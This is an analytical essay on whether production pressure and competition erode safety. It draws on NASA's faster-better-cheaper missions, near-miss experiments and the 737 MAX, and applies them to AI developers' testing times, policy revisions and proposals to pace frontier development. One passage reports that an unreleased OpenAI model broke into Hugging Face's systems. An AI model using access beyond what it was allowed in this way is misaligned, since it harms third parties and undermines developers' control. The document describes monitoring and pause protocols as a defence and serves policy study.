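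This endorsement is hard to test. The team found no established definition of FBC, so it wrote its own, which included proven engineering practices such as realistic testing and independent reviews. By that definition, a mission that failed for lack of testing was not following FBC properly, so its failure doesn't count against the policy. In practice, NASA had pressed its project managers to cut costs without any written policy on how to do it.

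Ward, a US Air Force officer who worked on military procurement, defended the policy by its results. Only ten of the 16 missions succeeded, or 63 percent, but he pointed out that all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single traditional mission to Saturn. He argued that NASA should count successes per dollar instead of per attempt, because it can make as many attempts as it likes but has limited money. He imagined a genie offering ten successful programmes and six failures for the price of one programme, and thought the offer would be worth taking even with 10,000 failures, if they added no cost.

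Cassini was unusually expensive, so a comparison with it favors FBC missions. In *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, Dillon and Madsen (2015) compared all the uncrewed missions that NASA launched between 1974 and 2007. They found that FBC missions produced more scientific publications per dollar than other types. They also argued that the stigma of the failed missions had discouraged NASA from learning from the policy. The number of publications is a poor measure of how important each one was, but it is a better test of the policy than a comparison with Cassini's price.

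Results per dollar is a sensible measure when a failure wastes only the money spent on that attempt and doesn't harm the others. Suppose a cheap programme spends $1 billion on ten missions and six succeed, while a careful one spends the same on two missions and both succeed. The cheap programme has done better by this measure. But if each failure also does $1 billion of damage to other people, its four failures have cost them $4 billion. A bad enough failure could also end the programme, and Ward's assumption that NASA can always try again would then be false.

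The policy's defenders accept much of this. Ward concedes that the genie's offer is unattractive for crewed flight, although he thinks cheaper crewed missions may be possible. Dillon and Madsen recommend that NASA set such demanding goals for science but not for human exploration. The FBC record therefore supports taking more risk with robotic probes, but it would not have justified taking more with the shuttle.

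Ward also argued that if FBC itself were flawed, its failures would have been spread evenly rather than bunched in 1999, but this assumes the pressure stayed constant. According to MacCormack, NASA demanded faster development and lower costs with each new mission. A small spacecraft typically takes more than four years to go from design to the end of its mission, so managers faced tougher targets before anyone knew whether earlier projects had succeeded under the old ones. By the time missions began to fail, NASA was already preparing many others that might have the same weaknesses. Rising pressure would therefore produce early successes followed by a run of failures.

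The sample is too small to confirm that explanation. Ward does not say where one of the six failures fell in the sequence, so it is left out here. If the other five had fallen at random among the remaining 15 missions, the chance of at least nine successes in the first ten would have been only about 1.7 percent, which suggests that something changed. But three of the four failures in 1999 were connected. Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander came from the same underfunded project, and Deep Space 2 was a set of small probes that travelled to Mars with Polar Lander. Counting the three as one failure raises that chance to about 11 percent.

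NASA also did not assign budgets or managers to missions at random. Mars Global Surveyor, another of the successes, had an experienced manager and used spare hardware and software from an earlier spacecraft, so its adequate margins may explain only part of its success.

### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat a near miss as a success. Their experiment could control what people knew, which NASA's record does not allow. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss that escaped failure by luck, or a failure. Ratings were similar after a success and a near miss, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure.

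Further experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Participants planned a rover's daily operations and could consult estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Near-miss information led people to feel safer and choose a riskier option, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was.

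Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Sandman points out that each harmless near miss teaches people something if they don't know how often near misses turn into accidents. Suppose a worker thinks the chance of disaster each time is equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent. After three harmless near misses, the lower figure is about 85 percent likely to be right, and the worker's overall estimate of the danger falls from 30 percent to about 16 percent. A worker who already knew the true chance would have no reason to revise it. Dillon and Tinsley's participants had failure data, so they had less excuse for treating good luck as evidence of safety.

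These experiments used imaginary missions and varied what people knew about past events, but not how much pressure they were under. They support the idea behind normalization of deviance, that people relax when nothing bad happens, but they do not show that deadlines make this worse.

In January 2014 Design World reported on research by Madsen and others that used NASA's database of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's importance. This fits the theory that production pressure hides warnings. But leaders who stress safety may also assign more staff to examine anomalies, and those staff would find more near misses.

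Later experiments have given the broader idea mixed support. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, found that people prompted to think concretely gave higher ratings to a manager responsible for a near miss than people prompted to think abstractly did. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed insurance supply and demand when people were uncertain what others would do, but did not change individual evaluations.

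Psychologists have also retested outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer et al., 2023) repeated a classic experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the attempt as successful. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a related finding that luck influenced how ethical people thought a decision was. None of these studies repeated Dillon and Tinsley's procedure, so they do not directly confirm the finding about NASA staff.

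## What experiments and company records show about the AI race

Participants in the near-miss experiments learned about past luck but did not compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would end.

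Unsafe moves also raised a player's private risk of a setback after winning or tying. The risk grew with the player's share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe moves half the time therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

The researchers had preregistered their main predictions, recording them before running the analysis, and the predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60 percent, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

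The positive findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. When both players had just chosen safe moves, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.113). When a player had just moved unsafely and the rival had moved safely, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction.

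Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which strategies with higher payoffs became more common. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but the researchers had chosen its strategies to match patterns in the same data, so this result is not an independent test.

This is weak evidence about companies. Every player was in a race, so the experiment cannot show that racing made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people too. And they made their choices without the engineers, customers and regulators who influence a company's decisions. The experiment is more useful as a hint to check company records for signs that developers change their precautions in response to rivals.

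### The argument from earlier disasters

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, looked for an answer in history. They compared the Challenger launch, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They found four mechanisms in the three cases and argue that all four are now present at AI companies:

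- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. They think that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution.
- **False assurance from past success** builds up as models pass their tests and cause no catastrophe. Each release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- **Structural secrecy** is the way an organisation's own divisions and reporting lines keep warnings from people who could act on them. Their evidence from AI companies includes safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products had taken priority.
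- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves companies to judge themselves. AI developers write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

Outsiders can check the last of these fairly easily, because the policies are public. The claim about the burden of proof has much less evidence behind it. Barkett and colleagues call the shift structurally identical to NASA's, but the works they cite include a mathematical race model by Armstrong and colleagues and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Neither records a decision inside an AI company in the way that testimony recorded the Challenger teleconference.

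At least one developer has endorsed the opposite rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, so the post is not evidence that the company already follows this rule.

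Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof that companies are normalizing deviance. Resignations and frequent policy changes would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose a test to distinguish the two but have not carried it out. Policy revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, whereas they should follow competitive events and use more permissive wording if deviance is becoming normal.

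### Time for testing

One fairly direct measure of production pressure is the time a developer allows for safety tests before it releases a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time. The Decoder described the reduction since GPT-4, released in 2023, as significant. But OpenAI was also automating some of its tests and supplementing them with in-depth reviews, and automation can fit the same checks into fewer days. A shorter test period is therefore a reason to ask whether OpenAI left anything out, but doesn't by itself show that it did.

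By 2026, developers were also testing and monitoring models long before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI did not say how many days its testers get before a release, so we cannot tell from its account whether the trend reported in 2025 has continued.

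### What the policies say about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

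Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause formally allows OpenAI to consider a rival's carelessness in its decisions, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has used it, and the company has promised to say so if it does. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified the new Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

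In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

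Outside readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had conceded. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* noted that the company had dropped its commitment to pause but had not lowered any existing protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credited it with admitting this openly.

In its current policy, Anthropic makes some promises about "highly capable" models that depend on its competitors. These are roughly models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no firm promise if a careless rival is close behind, although it says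 it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. In the race model, a leader's safety also falls as its lead shrinks.

Anthropic may soon have to act on these promises. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, according to which Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

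The policy's changelog also allows a rough version of the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed:

| Revision | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six | Frequent rounds had crowded out more thorough testing |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | The dangers at that level depended little on insiders stealing a model |
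| February 2026 | Stopped promising to limit its own risk regardless of rivals | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
| April 2026 | Let a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports | None in the changelog |
| July 2026 | Stopped counting its AI research threshold as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools are speeding it up | A steady trend may simply continue and not accelerate |

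Only the February 2026 revision openly cites competition, and it responded to a situation Anthropic expected, not to a particular rival's release. The April revision strengthened oversight. The October 2024 revision is harder to classify because it made the rule more permissive, but Anthropic's stated reason was something it had learned from testing. Each extension of Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals also looked sensible on its own. The changelog contains only the reasons Anthropic chose to publish, so a proper test would need an independent reviewer to compare the revisions with dated safety findings and rivals' releases.

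### Companies that slowed down

Some developers have accepted delays for safety. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

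OpenAI's account does not blame haste for the break-in. The pause counts as learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because it followed safety findings. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's pause is a counterexample, but it lasted only two weeks. In November OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

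Anthropic had held back a finished model earlier that year. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had improved sharply, so in April it gave the model only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales and used part of that time to let defenders prepare.

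These cases show that competition does not decide every choice. They don't establish how often companies choose caution, because a company has good reason to publicise a costly precaution and little reason to publicise a test it skipped. Accident investigations have the opposite bias, since they begin with failures.

### Proposals to slow down together

People inside the companies have asked for help with the pressure they describe. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Asking for the means to slow down is more modest than asking for an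 immediate halt.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

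A waiting period for every developer addresses the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its own commitments, because no developer loses its place by waiting. The argument fails if the law doesn't cover some important developers, which is why Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can handle audits and delays more easily than small ones. It is also a reason to be cautious about what executives say about competition, since "our rivals force us to hurry" is a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep building and also influence the rules. But his objection is about who would gain from a law, and the competitive pressure could be real even if Anthropic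 profited from that law.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures. He concedes that a company that leads to set an example also speeds up the whole field.

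### Why Boeing is a closer comparison than NASA

NASA's cases are an imperfect guide to a race. The shuttle programme was under pressure from budgets, a promised flight rate and a date for Node 2. Its contractors worried about losing business, but no rival was about to overtake the programme, so NASA could have moved its own deadlines without losing its position. The NASA record is therefore better evidence that pressure can wear down caution than it is for claims about rivals.

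The Boeing 737 MAX fits those claims better. In Barkett and colleagues' account, Airbus announced a new version of its A320, and Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737. It modified the 737, which was faster and cheaper and would spare airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

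Unlike the NASA cases, this account links a competitor's move to a series of engineering compromises. Oversight was also weak. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. AI developers likewise assess their own models under their own policies. But Barkett and colleagues chose the 737 MAX because it was a well-documented disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often competition leads to disaster.

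Will Hunt's 2020 study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, found that aviation companies were adopting AI slowly and cautiously in safety-critical systems, with little sign of a race to the bottom. Manufacturers and airlines compete hard, so competition does not have to lower safety. But AI developers have no close equivalent of aviation's strict certification rules or its highly visible accidents, so the study is only limited evidence that they will be as cautious.

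Safety margins are also harder to measure in AI models than in rocket boosters. Thiokol's engineers could take a booster apart after a flight and measure how much of an O-ring had burned away. When an AI model behaves oddly, it is often unclear whether the behaviour is a warning or normal for that kind of system. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot see. It also makes their own claim harder to establish, because someone has to measure a safety margin at least twice to show that it is shrinking.

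AI companies also discuss their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. After the Columbia accident, NASA's workers told investigators about schedule pressure that its managers denied. At AI companies, both executives and employees describe the pressure in public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on one day at the turn of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits. This openness should make warnings more likely to reach senior leaders. It may do less about the race itself, which in the race model can happen even when everyone knows the danger.
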